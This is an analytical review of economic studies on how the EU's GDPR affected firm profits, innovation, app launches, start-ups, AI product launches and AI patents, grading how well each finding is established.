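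The economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared firms by how much of its output their industry sells to the EU, instead of comparing Europe with America. A Korean exporter with European customers therefore counts as affected by the GDPR instead of being wrongly placed in the comparison group. An earlier version of their paper, written with Chinchih Chen, covered almost 700,000 firms in 61 countries.

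In the published version, which Decarolis and Firullo summarise, exposed firms' profits fell by 8% and their sales by 2% on average. Small and medium-sized firms bore most of the loss, and there was no significant effect on the largest technology companies.

The weakness of this design is that other European problems also hit the firms that sell most to Europe. If European customers cut their spending after May 2018 for some unrelated reason, Frey and Presidente would attribute part of the lost sales to the GDPR. However, two other studies Johnson covers also found worse performance. One compared European hospitals and found that the more data-dependent ones had lower revenue during the two years of preparation before May 2018. The other found that the GDPR improved firms' internal information, but that its burden outweighed this benefit and made them less efficient overall.

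Firms spent money on compliance, but the totals are unreliable. In 2017, the privacy association IAPP estimated from a survey that the Fortune Global 500, the world's largest companies by revenue, would spend $7.8 billion preparing for the GDPR. Decarolis and Firullo present this as money already spent by 2018, although the source they cite dates from 2017. Amazon, which has an interest in lighter data rules, funded their review, as they openly acknowledge. Most of what they report matches Johnson's account, but they presented a forecast as fact, which is a reason to check their figures against the original studies.

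Managers at technology firms told them in interviews that the largest continuing cost was working out what the law required, which the statistical studies miss. The managers said this cost more than the software and storage systems that economists usually measure. If they are right, clearer guidance could greatly reduce what firms spend to comply with the same law.

### New products in German firms

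None of the studies so far measures innovation itself, but *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) comes closest. It follows 6,190 German firms from 2011 to 2020 through an annual innovation survey and measures how much of each firm's sales came from new products. It separates products new to the whole market ("radical" innovations) from those new only to the firm ("incremental" innovations).

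Every German firm has to obey the GDPR, so the economists couldn't compare regulated firms with unregulated ones. Instead, they used a question from the 2019 survey that asked whether data protection rules had affected the firm's innovation. About 36% of firms said yes, and nearly nine in ten of those reported a negative effect. The economists compared these firms with those that said no, weighting the second group to match the first in size, age, industry, staff education and past innovation.

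They found no significant change in total sales of new products. Among affected firms, the share of sales from incremental innovations rose by 1.8 percentage points, while the share from radical innovations fell by 0.9 points. Martin and von Grafenstein describe these changes as small and write them as percentages, which makes the fall in radical innovation look smaller than it is. Radical innovations made up only about 2.0% of affected firms' sales after the GDPR. If the share would otherwise have been 2.9%, these firms lost almost a third of their sales from such products.

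The losses were concentrated in small and young firms. Radical sales fell by 1.6 points at firms with fewer than 20 employees and by 3.0 points at firms under 16 years old. Firms with 100 or more employees showed no significant change of either kind.

Blind and colleagues think that complying with the GDPR forced firms to tidy up their data, which helped them improve existing products but left less time and money for new ones. Martin and von Grafenstein suggest instead that firms may have altered their products to comply with the law and then reported the altered versions as innovations. Even firms that called the GDPR an obstacle had higher incremental sales, which is easier to explain if they didn't think much of those innovations. The sales figures can't distinguish between the two explanations, because sales of an altered product count as incremental sales whether the changes improved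 it or only made it comply with the law.

The main reason for doubt is how the economists chose the affected group. If a firm's most ambitious product failed in 2018, its manager had a reason to name data protection as an obstacle in the 2019 survey, whether or not it was the true cause. The firm would then be in the affected group partly because its radical sales had fallen. Blind and colleagues reply that the questions about sales and regulation were far apart in a long questionnaire. They also tried false starting dates of 2014 and 2016 and found no effect. This suggests that earlier trends don't explain the result, but the test wouldn't detect managers blaming the law for a failure in 2018.

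They acknowledge that German firms may have exaggerated the law's influence because Germany is unusually sensitive about privacy. They also warn that the results cover one country over a short period, and that radical innovations can take years to reach the market. Like any comparison within Europe, theirs does not capture costs that both groups bore.

### Websites, weak enforcement and missing visitors

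Studies of websites show most clearly how estimates of the GDPR's effects depend on enforcement. In one study that Martin and von Grafenstein describe, European sites cut their use of outside technology, such as advertising trackers, by about 15% immediately after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, but reversed most of that cut by the end of the year. On news sites, the average number of third-party cookies fell from about 87 to 32, then rose to 58.

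A researcher who stopped collecting data in July 2018 would therefore find a much larger effect than one who continued until December, even if both measured accurately. But regulators didn't fine the online advertising industry until the end of 2020, according to Johnson, so the recovery is poor evidence that websites could have carried on as before under strict enforcement. Compliance was also incomplete beyond websites. Six years after the GDPR took effect, nearly 80% of German companies said they hadn't fully implemented it.

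Some effects that people attribute to the GDPR are partly due to the ePrivacy Directive of 2002. Decarolis and Firullo explain that most problems with cookie banners arise under that directive. The GDPR tightened the definition of consent that the directive relies on, and its large fines may have frightened firms into obeying both laws. Even a correct estimate of what changed after May 2018 may therefore measure the combined effect of the two.

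Website traffic is even harder to measure. Many sites count visitors with analytics software, some of which records only people who agree to tracking. If 1,000 Europeans visit an online shop each week and 120 of them refuse tracking after the GDPR, the software will record 880 visitors, an apparent drop of 12%, even though the actual number hasn't changed.

Samuel Goldberg and colleagues faced this problem when they used data from Adobe's analytics service. Recorded page views and online sales fell by about 12% after the GDPR, but visitors who refused tracking and so went unrecorded could explain much of the fall. The economists calculated that the real loss was at least about 0.5%. Decarolis and Firullo cite the study's falls of 11.7% in traffic and 13.3% in revenue without mentioning the missing visitors. A politician who relied on their summary could overstate the loss more than twentyfold.

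Refusals can distort even a simple count of users. Before the GDPR, someone who regularly deleted cookies looked like several people, each with a short browsing history. If that person now refuses tracking, several apparent users disappear from the data. The remaining users look more active on average, even if nobody has changed how much they browse.

The studies of profits and venture deals avoid this problem because accounts and investment records don't depend on anyone's consent.

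### Why the strictest reviewers still find harm

Martin and von Grafenstein planned to call their review "Much Ado about Little?" because they expected modest effects. They changed the title after reading the evidence, even though they excluded three prominent studies.

One was the cloud study, and another was a widely cited paper on mobile apps, which they think mistook a clean-up of Google's app store for an effect of the GDPR. The third claimed that privacy laws drove clinical trials out of Europe. It drew a straight line through the number of trials from 2011 to May 2018, extended it to July 2021 and treated the gap between the line and the actual number as the laws' effect. But the numbers had fluctuated a lot before May 2018, and the later period included the Covid pandemic, which the study didn't account for. It also grouped the EU with countries whose privacy laws the EU accepts as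 adequate. Trials fell in those countries but only levelled off in the EU, where the GDPR should have had the greater effect.

The two reviewers base their negative conclusion on the German innovation study, the venture studies and many surveys and case reports. In a 2019 survey by the German research institute ZEW, 35% of firms said the GDPR had complicated innovation, fewer than 5% said it had helped and 40% saw no effect. BitKom, Germany's digital industry association, found that in 2019, 14% of firms had lost or abandoned innovation projects because of the GDPR. In its surveys since 2020, that share has ranged from 56% to 100%.

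The effects may have taken time to appear, as Martin and von Grafenstein suggest, but a share that at least quadruples in a year could also reflect a change in the question or in who answered it. A result of 100% is hard to believe for any question about German business, and BitKom's members have a reason to report harm because they want lighter rules. The ZEW figures are more credible, and they still show seven times as many firms reporting harm as benefit.

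Surveys like these are good evidence that many managers find the GDPR an obstacle. They can't measure how much innovation Europe lost, because a firm that dropped a minor feature counts the same as one that gave up a new medical device. Firms also have no reason to report projects that the law rightly stopped.

The case reports come mainly from medicine. A Scandinavian research group wrote that it spent more time on GDPR compliance than on research during a three-year project. At a large German university hospital, researchers who wanted to share clinical data shared very little. National laws and cautious officials caused some of these problems. A study of medical registry research in Finland found no harm from the GDPR but did find harm from a later national law.

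All this evidence suggests that the GDPR did some harm, and the sources don't all share the same possible biases. A boom in American technology could bias the cloud and venture studies, and managers' readiness to complain could bias the survey of German firms, but neither problem would affect both kinds of evidence. The finding of some harm is therefore more credible than any one estimate. The agreement between sources doesn't help much in judging the size of the loss. The reviewers say few studies quantify it, and those that do mostly find it small.

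The reviewers disagree about the cause. Martin, a political scientist, thinks the law restricts the use of data too much and wants to relax its requirements. Von Grafenstein, a lawyer, thinks the text is more permissive than firms believe and blames uncertainty and excessive caution, especially in Germany. No study has tested which is right, because all parts of the GDPR took effect on the same day.

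### Does regulation explain only 2% of the gap?

Supporters of regulation can now cite *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a discussion paper from the London School of Economics that attributes about 2% of the gap in research intensity between the EU and the US to regulatory stringency. Research intensity is spending on research and development (R&D) as a share of GDP. The estimate is based on data from 33 countries between 2005 and 2023.

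The method estimates how strongly each of six factors is associated with research spending, then multiplies that estimate by the difference in that factor between the EU and the US. Suppose an extra euro of venture capital is associated with 10 cents of extra research spending, and the US has €5 more venture capital per person. Venture capital would then account for 50 cents of the gap in research spending per person. Regulation accounted for an estimated 1.7% of the gap, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.0% to +9.7%.

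The largest problem with the 2% estimate is its measure of regulation, the OECD's index of product market regulation. The index covers rules that restrict competition, such as licensing requirements and state ownership, but not privacy law. A country could adopt the GDPR without changing its score, so the 2% isn't an estimate of the GDPR's effect.

The shares also don't add up:

| Factor | Share of the gap |
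|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Industry composition | 48% |
| Public R&D spending | 34% |
| Venture capital | 12% |
| Market integration | 8% |
| Regulation | 1.7% |
| Total | 154.7% |

Tomić and Dragičević say that the total can exceed 100% because the factors overlap. But in an ordinary decomposition, a total of 155% means that the six factors predict a gap 55% larger than the real one, and something outside the model must offset the excess. The 1.7% therefore shouldn't be read as a share of a total that adds up to 100%.

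Two of the factors don't belong in the same calculation as regulation. Public R&D is part of the total R&D that the economists are trying to explain, so it is bound to look important. Regulation may also affect venture capital. If the GDPR deterred investors and research fell as a result, the method would attribute the loss to venture capital rather than to the GDPR.

The confidence intervals also look too narrow. By the paper's own test, the link between market integration and research spending could easily be due to chance, yet the interval for market integration's share of the gap, 2.1% to 13.9%, excludes zero. These results are hard to reconcile because both come from the same estimated relationship.

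Tomić and Dragičević also test the GDPR directly, using patent applications for computer security and encryption. Between 2015–17 and 2019–22, these grew by 23% in the EU and 47% in the US. When they kept only "high quality" patents, growth was faster in the EU, at 71% compared with 44% in the US. But they defined high quality as having applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three. This doesn't measure how good an invention is, and it favours the EU because a team from Paris, Munich and Milan qualifies while one from Boston, Austin and Seattle doesn't.

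Security patents are also unlikely to show harm, because the GDPR requires firms to protect personal data, which increases demand for encryption. These patents could increase even if firms that wanted to use the data for other purposes suffered heavy losses.

Another test compared the EU with an artificial benchmark made from 70% American and 30% Japanese data. The EU's share of privacy patents ended up 4.6 percentage points below this benchmark. To judge whether that gap could be chance, the paper repeated the analysis for each of 11 other countries as if that country had adopted the GDPR. The EU's result ranked third out of 12, which gives a p-value of 3/12, or 0.25. Even a first-place ranking would have given a p-value of 1/12, or about 0.08, so the test could never have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper also reports signs that European and comparison patents were already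 following different trends before the GDPR.

The EU's R&D spending rose from 1.98% of GDP before the GDPR to 2.19% afterwards. The gap with the US widened steadily from 2005 and did not widen faster in 2018. European digital firms' R&D spending stayed between 15% and 18% of the American level from 2010 to 2022. A collapse in research after the GDPR is therefore very unlikely. A moderate loss is still possible, since even a fall from 18% to 15%, which is within that range, would be a drop of one sixth.

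The economists go further and write that the deregulation argument "finds no empirical support", but their evidence doesn't justify that. They show that research kept growing, which contradicts the claim that the GDPR made it shrink, but not the weaker claim in the better GDPR studies that Europe grew less than it otherwise would have.

### How well each finding is established

In this table, "strong" means different kinds of evidence agree and no known flaw could plausibly reverse the finding. "Moderate" means the direction of the effect is probably right but its size is uncertain. "Weak" means another explanation is about as likely.

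| Finding | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with the GDPR cost firms money and staff time | Strong | Surveys and interviews agree, though estimates of the total are unreliable |
| Websites cut tracking in May 2018, and much of it returned within months | Strong | Several research teams observed the websites directly |
| The EU had fewer venture deals in the short run | Moderate | The losses follow exposure to the GDPR, but spillovers make the 26% uncertain |
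| Firms more exposed to the GDPR earned lower profits, especially small ones | Moderate | Studies with different designs agree, but other European shocks could contribute |
| German firms shifted from radical to incremental innovation | Moderate to weak | Blind and colleagues had good data over ten years, but firms classified themselves |
| The GDPR caused EU firms to store 26% less data | Weak | The gap is real, but manufacturers account for the largest reductions |
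| The GDPR made data 22% more expensive | Weak | Demirer and colleagues inferred the price from a disputed model |
| The GDPR reduced website traffic by about 12% | Weak | Visitors who refused tracking disappeared from the records |
| The GDPR reduced the total amount of innovation in Europe | Weak to moderate | Martin and von Grafenstein find many signs of harm, but the German study found no fall in total sales of new products |
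| Regulation explains only 2% of the research gap with the US | Weak | Tomić and Dragičević used an index that doesn't measure privacy law |

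## Do app counts, startup counts and launch dates measure welfare?

Even an accurate count of the apps, start-ups and deals that Europe lost to the GDPR wouldn't show how much welfare it lost, because some of them were worth far more than others. One group of economists has tried to turn a count into a welfare estimate, using data from Google's app store.

### The apps that disappeared

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on the Google Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. No full catalogue of apps exists, so they started from a partial list and kept adding the apps that Google suggested as similar. Every quarter they checked which apps were still available and how many user ratings each had received. They used new ratings as a stand-in for usage because Google shows installations only in broad ranges.

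About 100,000 apps disappeared from the store each quarter until autumn 2017, compared with about 600,000 in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. Over the surrounding year, 1.4 million apps disappeared, roughly 1.1 million more than usual. Launches of new apps fell by 47.2%.

ITIF (2022) announced in a headline that more than a third of all apps had left the store because of the GDPR, but those apps accounted for only about 3.3% of all use. Janßen and colleagues accept that losing them may have mattered little to users, since a developer who drops an existing app already knows that few people want it. They think most of the harm came from apps that nobody launched, because a developer has to guess how popular a new app will be before building it.

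### Can developers foresee a hit?

Suppose that without the GDPR, developers would launch 1,000 apps worth 100 units in total, and that 10 hits account for 90 of those units. The other 990 apps share the remaining 10. If the law stops half the apps at random, it stops five hits on average, and the expected loss is 50 units. If it stops the 500 least valuable apps, developers still launch all 10 hits, and the loss is about 5 units. Developers launch 500 fewer apps in both cases, but the expected loss is about ten times as large when the law stops apps at random.

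The GDPR makes apps more expensive to launch, so developers give up the projects they expect to earn least. If they predict success well, they give up only apps that would have failed, but if they can't, they also give up some successful ones.

Janßen and colleagues tested this by looking at how much people used the apps that developers did launch. If success is completely unpredictable, halving the number of new apps should also halve their combined use. Relative to the number of Android users, the combined use of apps launched after the GDPR was 45.3% lower than that of earlier apps at the same age, almost the same as the fall in launches. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40.0%, slightly less than launches did, which suggests that developers can predict success a little.

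A maturing market could produce the same test result. As people settle on the apps they already have, new apps attract less use, with or without a privacy law. If that happened while launches were falling, the missing apps were worth less than the test implies.

### From lost apps to lost welfare

The economists then estimated consumer surplus, which is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In their model, each user chooses between the available apps and no new app. They took the apps available in mid-2017, removed 47.2% of them at random and recalculated the surplus. Over 500 repetitions, surplus fell by an average of 32%. The loss is smaller than 47% because users in the model can switch to a similar app when their favourite is missing.

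Nobody has observed a 32% fall. It is a prediction for the time when developers have launched every available app under the GDPR, which would take years, since one app in ten in the sample was almost four years old or older. The prediction also changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Loss of consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Success is unpredictable and apps are moderately good substitutes | 32% |
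| Apps are poorer substitutes | 34% |
| Apps are much closer substitutes | 13% |
| The number of apps falls by a third instead of 47.2% | About 20% |
| Developers have slight foresight | 17.5% |

The estimated loss falls from 32% to 17.5% if developers have a little foresight, with a correlation of only 0.12 between their guess about an app's quality and its true quality. Such weak foresight makes a large difference because so much of the value comes from a few apps, and developers who recognise even some of these will still launch them. Janßen and colleagues chose 0.12 because it reproduces the observed fall in successful apps, so the 17.5% estimate fits that evidence better than the 32% one. Their abstract gives the larger figure, as "about a third", and ITIF repeated it.

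Their dollar amounts are less reliable than their percentages. They put the fall in surplus at $14.4 billion a quarter, but they warn that they have no good estimate of how users respond to prices, which they would need to convert surplus into money.

An app that mostly takes users from a rival earns money for its developer but adds little for users, so developers can launch more apps than are worth the cost of building them. Janßen and colleagues calculate that if the true surplus before the GDPR was less than 28% of their estimate, the store had too many apps. In that case, some of the fall in launches would have been a gain.

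### Did Google remove the apps?

So far this assumes that the GDPR caused the losses. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) instead attributed them to Google, which was clearing outdated, copied and low-quality apps out of its store. They point out that the number of apps in Google's store fell by more than 116,000 in a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied, and had fallen by half a million by the end of April. The number in Apple's store stayed flat between the first and second quarters, although the GDPR applies to iPhone apps too. In *GDPR* (2025), a discussion paper for an academic conference, the French data protection authority, CNIL, also attributes the losses to Google's actions.

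Janßen and colleagues had concluded that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to explain the exits. The Oxford researchers reply that Janßen's team missed a rule Google announced in December 2017, which required apps to work with recent versions of Android. But Google applied the rule to new apps from August 2018 and to updates from November 2018, so it can't have caused a fall in March, though a purge of spam and copies could have.

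Two other patterns fit both explanations. Of the apps that requested sensitive data, such as contacts or location, 29.7% left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the others. Either the GDPR or Google's campaign against apps that collected such data without a privacy policy would have this effect. Of the apps by EU developers, 42.1% left within a year, while the share in six distant countries, including India and Japan, ranged from 37.7% to 50%. The economists conclude that the GDPR affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide purge by Google would produce the same pattern.

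The GDPR clearly drove out some apps. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so it may understate the losses. Even so, its results are far from enough to show that the GDPR drove out a third of the world's Android apps.

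The fall in launches is harder to blame on Google, because launches in Apple's store also fell by about half. The University of Oxford researchers' figures for Apple cover the total number of apps, which can stay steady while launches fall if fewer old apps leave. But launches were already falling in both stores before May 2018. Developers may have been anticipating the GDPR, as Janßen and colleagues argue, but Apple also tightened its rules against copied and template-based apps in 2017. Launches on Google Play kept falling, from roughly 200,000 a quarter before the GDPR to about 60,000 by 2020. A law that took effect in 2018 doesn't obviously explain that continuing decline. The GDPR probably caused part of the fall, but nobody knows how much.

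If Google did cause many of the exits, the welfare estimate is also doubtful. The economists used changes in the number of apps to estimate how readily people switch between them. This method works only if the number changed for reasons unrelated to what users wanted. A purge of bad apps, together with Google's 2018 changes to its search results, would violate that condition.

### Start-ups and venture deals

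Start-up counts have the same weakness. A firm that will employ thousands counts the same as one that will close within a year. There is no correction as convenient as app ratings, and a start-up's value may take ten years to appear.

Garicano's post for Silicon Continent cites both fewer app launches and fewer venture deals as evidence that innovation has slowed. He reports that early-stage deals in the EU fell by 34% relative to the US, more than deals overall. By the logic of the app study, the larger fall in early-stage deals is a bad sign. Investors can see a late-stage firm's sales before deciding, but they know least about the youngest firms and so are most likely to turn away a future success among them.

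Researchers could apply the same test to start-ups. They could count how many European firms founded before and after the GDPR survived for five years or reached, say, €10 million in sales. If successes fell by as much as deals did, the lost deals were valuable. If successes hardly fell, investors mostly turned down firms that would have failed. Eight years after the GDPR took effect, some of the later firms are old enough for the comparison, although the pandemic and higher interest rates would complicate it.

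Counts of closures are ambiguous too. Johnson describes a British study in which industries that the privacy regulator scrutinised more closely had 12% fewer new firms and 13% more closures than other industries. Such counts include both firms that close because they can't afford a lawyer, which are probably a loss, and firms that close because they made their money by selling data illegally, which probably aren't.

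A law can also raise the number of start-ups without making anyone better off. By 2023 there were 368 vendors of privacy technology, almost eight times as many as in 2017. Some of these new technology firms sell products that protect people's data, but customers often buy the software only because the law requires records and consent forms. The start-ups' income from those sales is a compliance cost for their customers.

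Founders who move abroad create a different problem for startup counts. If an engineer from Lyon starts a company in New York instead of Paris, the European count falls by one, but the world has as many startups as before, and people in France can probably still use the product. Europe does lose wages, taxes and the skills that employees would have taken to other local firms. This makes Europe less competitive, but the loss of welfare is much smaller than if the company had never existed. If the engineer joins Airbus instead of starting a company, the loss is what the startup would have been worth minus the value of the engineer's work at Airbus.

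Lost revenue is no better a measure of welfare. Garicano mentions a small Spanish company whose database of business contacts shrank from 300,000 firms to 15,000 on the day the GDPR took effect, because it needed their consent. The company was certainly worse off, but many of the other 285,000 firms were presumably happy to receive fewer sales emails, and revenue figures don't include that benefit.

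### AI products that arrive late

Critics of European regulation often point to AI products that Americans could use first. These cases are easier to date than a missing start-up:

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Gap | Rule blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | Under 4 months | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act |
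| Meta AI assistant | 27 September 2023 | 20 March 2025 | Almost 18 months | GDPR |

In June 2023, Google postponed the European launch of Bard, planned for that week, after the Irish data protection authority said Google had not given it enough information about privacy. By July, Google had added clearer explanations and more control over stored conversations, so Europeans got a somewhat better product after a longer wait.

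Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms open parts of their systems to rivals. This is fairly plausible, because Apple released the same features on time for Macs in the EU, and the law doesn't cover the Mac's operating system. But Apple released the French, German, Italian and Spanish versions worldwide on 31 March 2025, so a German speaker in Zurich, outside the EU, waited as long for the German version as one in Munich. The law delayed the product mainly for people in the EU who were willing to use it in English.

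Meta's case is the weakest. In June 2024 the Irish authority asked it to postpone training its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta responded that it could not launch its assistant in Europe, because without local data it could offer only a "second-rate experience". Nine months later it launched the assistant there with a model not trained on EU users' data. Meta had also already gone more than eight months without launching in the EU when the authority made its request, so nearly half of the gap can't be due to this dispute.

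A company has reasons to blame a law for a delayed launch even when the law isn't the main cause. It may want the law changed, and blaming a regulator sounds better to customers than admitting that the translation wasn't finished. The explanation may still be true, but it shouldn't count for much without other evidence, such as an internal launch plan from before the dispute or a comparison like the one between Macs and iPhones.

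Anonymity removes some of an interviewee's public relations motive. An executive at a global technology company told Decarolis and Firullo that it had been training models on its AI users' data in the US for nearly a year, and would have done the same in Europe if the privacy rules there had been similar. This is more specific than most press releases, but nobody outside the company can check it, and the executive knew the interview was for a paper on the GDPR's economic effects.

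Even a delay that a law did cause does much less harm than a cancellation. Suppose an assistant is worth €20 a year to each user for five years, until something better replaces it. Cancelling the European launch costs each user €100, while delaying it five months costs about €8. The loss is smaller if people can use a rival in the meantime, as Europeans waiting for Bard could use ChatGPT. It could be larger for a business that wants to build a product on the delayed one, because its competitors abroad get a head start.

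### The benefits that the counts leave out

The executive described a cost to the company, but some of its European users would consider it a benefit that nobody used their conversations for training. CNIL complains in *The economic impact of GDPR* that most studies focus on costs and capture too little of the benefits to firms and individuals. Johnson, who is more critical of the law's effects, concedes that economists may have neglected its intended consequences.

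The app study is one of the few that measure privacy as well as app counts. About 50% of new apps requested at least one privacy-sensitive permission before the GDPR, and about 44% did afterwards. Weighted by popularity, the share fell from 57% to 47%. In Janßen and colleagues' regressions, the fall was 6.5 percentage points, but only 2.3 after they allowed for an existing downward trend.

They then estimate the dollar value of the improvement. The average app requested 0.1 fewer sensitive permissions after the GDPR, people use about 45 apps, and earlier research valued each permission at between $0.25 and $2.50 a year. Multiplying these gives a benefit of $1.13 to $11.25 per user per year, compared with a loss of $28.74 from the missing apps.

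This is weaker evidence against the law than it looks, because the loss is $28.74 only if an app's success is completely unpredictable. If success is slightly predictable, which fits the data on successful apps, the loss is about $16, not far above the top estimate of the benefit. Permission counts also measure only what an app requests access to, not whether the developer sells the data, protects it or deletes it when someone asks.

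Surveys can cover more of the law, but their results vary widely. Johnson describes one that asked Polish university students, before the GDPR took effect, how much they would pay for four of its data rights. Their answers added up to €6.50 a month, or €78 a year. Students aren't typical, they weren't spending real money, and someone who would pay for each right separately might not pay the full sum for all four. CNIL cites a British estimate that more control over personal data is worth £1.1 billion a year, or about £16 per person.

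People's behavior casts some doubt on the high figures. Decarolis and Firullo cite an experiment in which more than half of users accepted cookies even when the banner didn't push them to. But people may also undervalue protection if they have never had their identity stolen. In CNIL's *Cybercrime*, many respondents said they took the risk more seriously after a data breach.

CNIL has tried to avoid these problems by estimating a benefit in avoided losses. A firm doesn't bear all the damage when its security is breached. In the model CNIL uses, a firm that would lose €400,000 in a breach should spend €60,000 on security for its own sake. If the breach also causes other people losses equal to 20% of the firm's own, the best amount for society is about €75,000. The firm has no reason to spend the extra €15,000 unless it must notify customers of a breach, in which case they learn who lost their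 data and can leave.

In *Cybersecurity Economics and the Benefits of GDPR* (2025), CNIL estimated that this duty saves between €585 million and €1.4 billion in the EU from reduced identity theft alone, with 82% of the savings going to companies. It took the cost of identity theft from a survey of 6,394 Europeans, assumed that notification reduces cases by 2.5% or 6.1%, and added the online sales that firms lose when victims become more cautious.

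CNIL didn't observe any of these savings. The 2.5% and 6.1% come from studies of notification laws in American states, so the estimate assumes that Europe responded as America did. Germany and the Netherlands already had notification duties before the GDPR, so the law changed less there. CNIL's figures are also inconsistent. Before adding lost sales, it equates a 2.5% saving with €405 million, which implies about €16 billion in direct losses from identity theft, but it puts those losses at €6 billion to €15 billion.

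CNIL also had to guess how long victims stay cautious. It assumed that the effect fades by either 0.5% or 1% a week, and the slower rate doubles the estimate of lost sales per victim. Lost sales are also a flawed measure of benefits, just as they are of costs, because a person who buys less online still has the money.

CNIL enforces the GDPR, so it has an interest in finding benefits, but it calls the figure preliminary. It left out ransomware and the effects of encryption and collecting less data, so the full benefit could be well above €1.4 billion. Its evidence that firms improved their security is less convincing. The share of French firms that had updated their security protocols in the past year rose from 14.2% in 2015 to 18.3% in 2019, then fell to 12.1% in 2022.

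| What the estimate covers | Value per person per year |
|---|---|
| Loss from missing apps, if success is unpredictable | $28.74 |
| Loss from missing apps, with slight foresight | About $16 |
| Benefit of fewer sensitive permissions | $1.13 to $11.25 |
| Benefit of four data rights, according to Polish students | €78 |
| Benefit of more control over data in the UK | About £16 |
| Benefit of less identity theft in the EU | About €0.30 to €0.80 |

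The last figure divides CNIL's total by the four years it covers and by about 450 million people. Subtracting these benefits from these costs would not give the GDPR's net effect, because some figures cover a single effect and others cover much of the law. Someone could make the law look very good or very bad by choosing one cost and one benefit from the table.

### What a welfare measure for AI would need

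CNIL's discussion paper proposes adding the net effect on firms to the effect on individuals. For AI, the individuals have to include people who never chose to use the system, such as job applicants whom a CV-sorting tool rejects. These applicants don't pay for the tool or rate it in an app store, so sales and ratings wouldn't reveal harm to them.

For products that people use willingly, economists have a better method than counting launches. They have measured the value of free services such as Facebook by offering people money to stop using them for a few weeks. A similar experiment could show how much Europeans lose when a chatbot arrives late, taking into account how easily they can switch to another one.

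Measuring the effects on people assessed by AI systems requires a different kind of data. In an invented example, 20 CV-sorting tools screen 10 million applications a year, and the AI Act's high-risk rules drive half of the tools off the market. The ten that leave were unpopular and screened only 500,000 of those applications. Their customers switch to other tools at an extra cost of €2 per application, or €1 million in total. The ten remaining providers each spend €100,000 on compliance, which adds another €1 million.

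Suppose the tools that left wrongly rejected one more applicant in every 100 than the remaining tools do. The rules then prevent 5,000 wrongful rejections a year. If each one costs the applicant and the employer a combined €500, the benefit is €2.5 million a year and the rules produce a net gain of €500,000. If the difference was one applicant in 200, the benefit is €1.25 million and the rules produce a net loss of €750,000, although the market loses half its products in both cases.

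The tools' error rate is missing, but it can be measured, unlike harms so rare that a decade may pass without one. Researchers could run the same test CVs through each tool and compare the results with the judgement of experienced recruiters. The high-risk rules for recruitment apply from December 2027, so anyone who wants a baseline from before then has about a year to collect it.

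## What the GDPR has done to AI itself

So far the GDPR has mostly served as an analogy for AI rules, but AI developers also have to obey it. A company that trains a chatbot on web pages collects names, opinions and sometimes medical histories, and the GDPR covers this data even if the pages are public. Researchers can therefore measure some of the law's effects on AI directly. They have compared AI patents before and after the GDPR and studied what happened to programmers in Italy when the country's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT.

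### AI patents

In *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation*, Peter Leroe-Munoz warns policymakers that AI innovation fell by more than 10% under the GDPR. He leads technology policy at the Bay Area Council, a San Francisco-area business association. His figure comes from Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau's *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (2025).

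Yoon and his co-authors used US patent office records of about 560,000 AI patents, covering 48 countries from 2000 to 2019, to compare EU members with countries that have weaker privacy laws. They adjusted for research spending, economic growth, population and other differences. After what they call the GDPR's announcement, EU countries produced 10.8% fewer AI patents a year than expected from the comparison group's trend.

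But they date the announcement to 2011, when the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, published its views on reforming the old directive. The Commission didn't propose the GDPR until January 2012, and the law didn't apply until May 2018, so more than seven of the nine "after" years came before any firm had to comply. Some firms do prepare early, but it's unlikely that inventors cut back in 2011 because of a law the Commission hadn't yet proposed.

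Deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, took off in 2012. If European firms were slower to adopt it for some unrelated reason, such as a shortage of capital, this method would wrongly attribute the delay to the GDPR.

Yoon and colleagues have some good evidence. The two groups of countries showed no sign of diverging between 2003 and 2010, and the result held when the researchers left out the countries with the most people or the most patents. It also held for AI publications and AI companies. A footnote adds that the effect remains with a starting date of 2016 or 2018, but this check is weaker than it looks, because a loss that began earlier would also show up with those dates. If the EU had kept pace until the end of 2011, then fallen 10% behind and stayed there, a starting date of 2018 would give an average gap of about 3% before and 10% after. The method would then show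 a loss of about 7% even though nothing changed in 2018.

The study's results on national culture are another reason for doubt. The researchers estimate that EU countries with low "power distance" (acceptance of hierarchy) gained AI patents relative to the comparison group after 2011, while those with high power distance lost them. They suggest that inventors in hierarchical countries obey privacy rules more. That might explain a smaller loss in the less hierarchical countries, but not a gain. It seems more likely that AI patenting grew at different rates in these countries for reasons unrelated to the GDPR.

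They also misread some of their own coefficients. They write that EU countries with low scores for "indulgence" produced about 103% fewer AI patents, which is impossible. The correct figure is about 64%. The same mistake hardly affects the main result, which should be 10.2% instead of 10.8%.

Leroe-Munoz makes the evidence sound more direct than it is. He says the GDPR took effect in 2018, then refers to results "over a seven-year period", but the data include only the first 20 months in which the law applied. Dau, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that data protection rules make it harder for domestic AI companies to compete with global rivals, but the study counts patents, publications and companies and doesn't measure sales or market shares.

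### A shift towards AI that needs less data

*Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) has a more convincing design. It sorts AI patents by how much data the technology needs, using applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. It then compares applicants more exposed to EU markets with those less exposed, before and after the GDPR.

Applicants more exposed to the GDPR filed more patents for data-saving AI and fewer for data-intensive AI, and firms based in the EU accounted for most of the change. This shift would be expected from a law that makes personal data harder to use, whereas a general slump in European technology would probably have reduced both kinds of patent.

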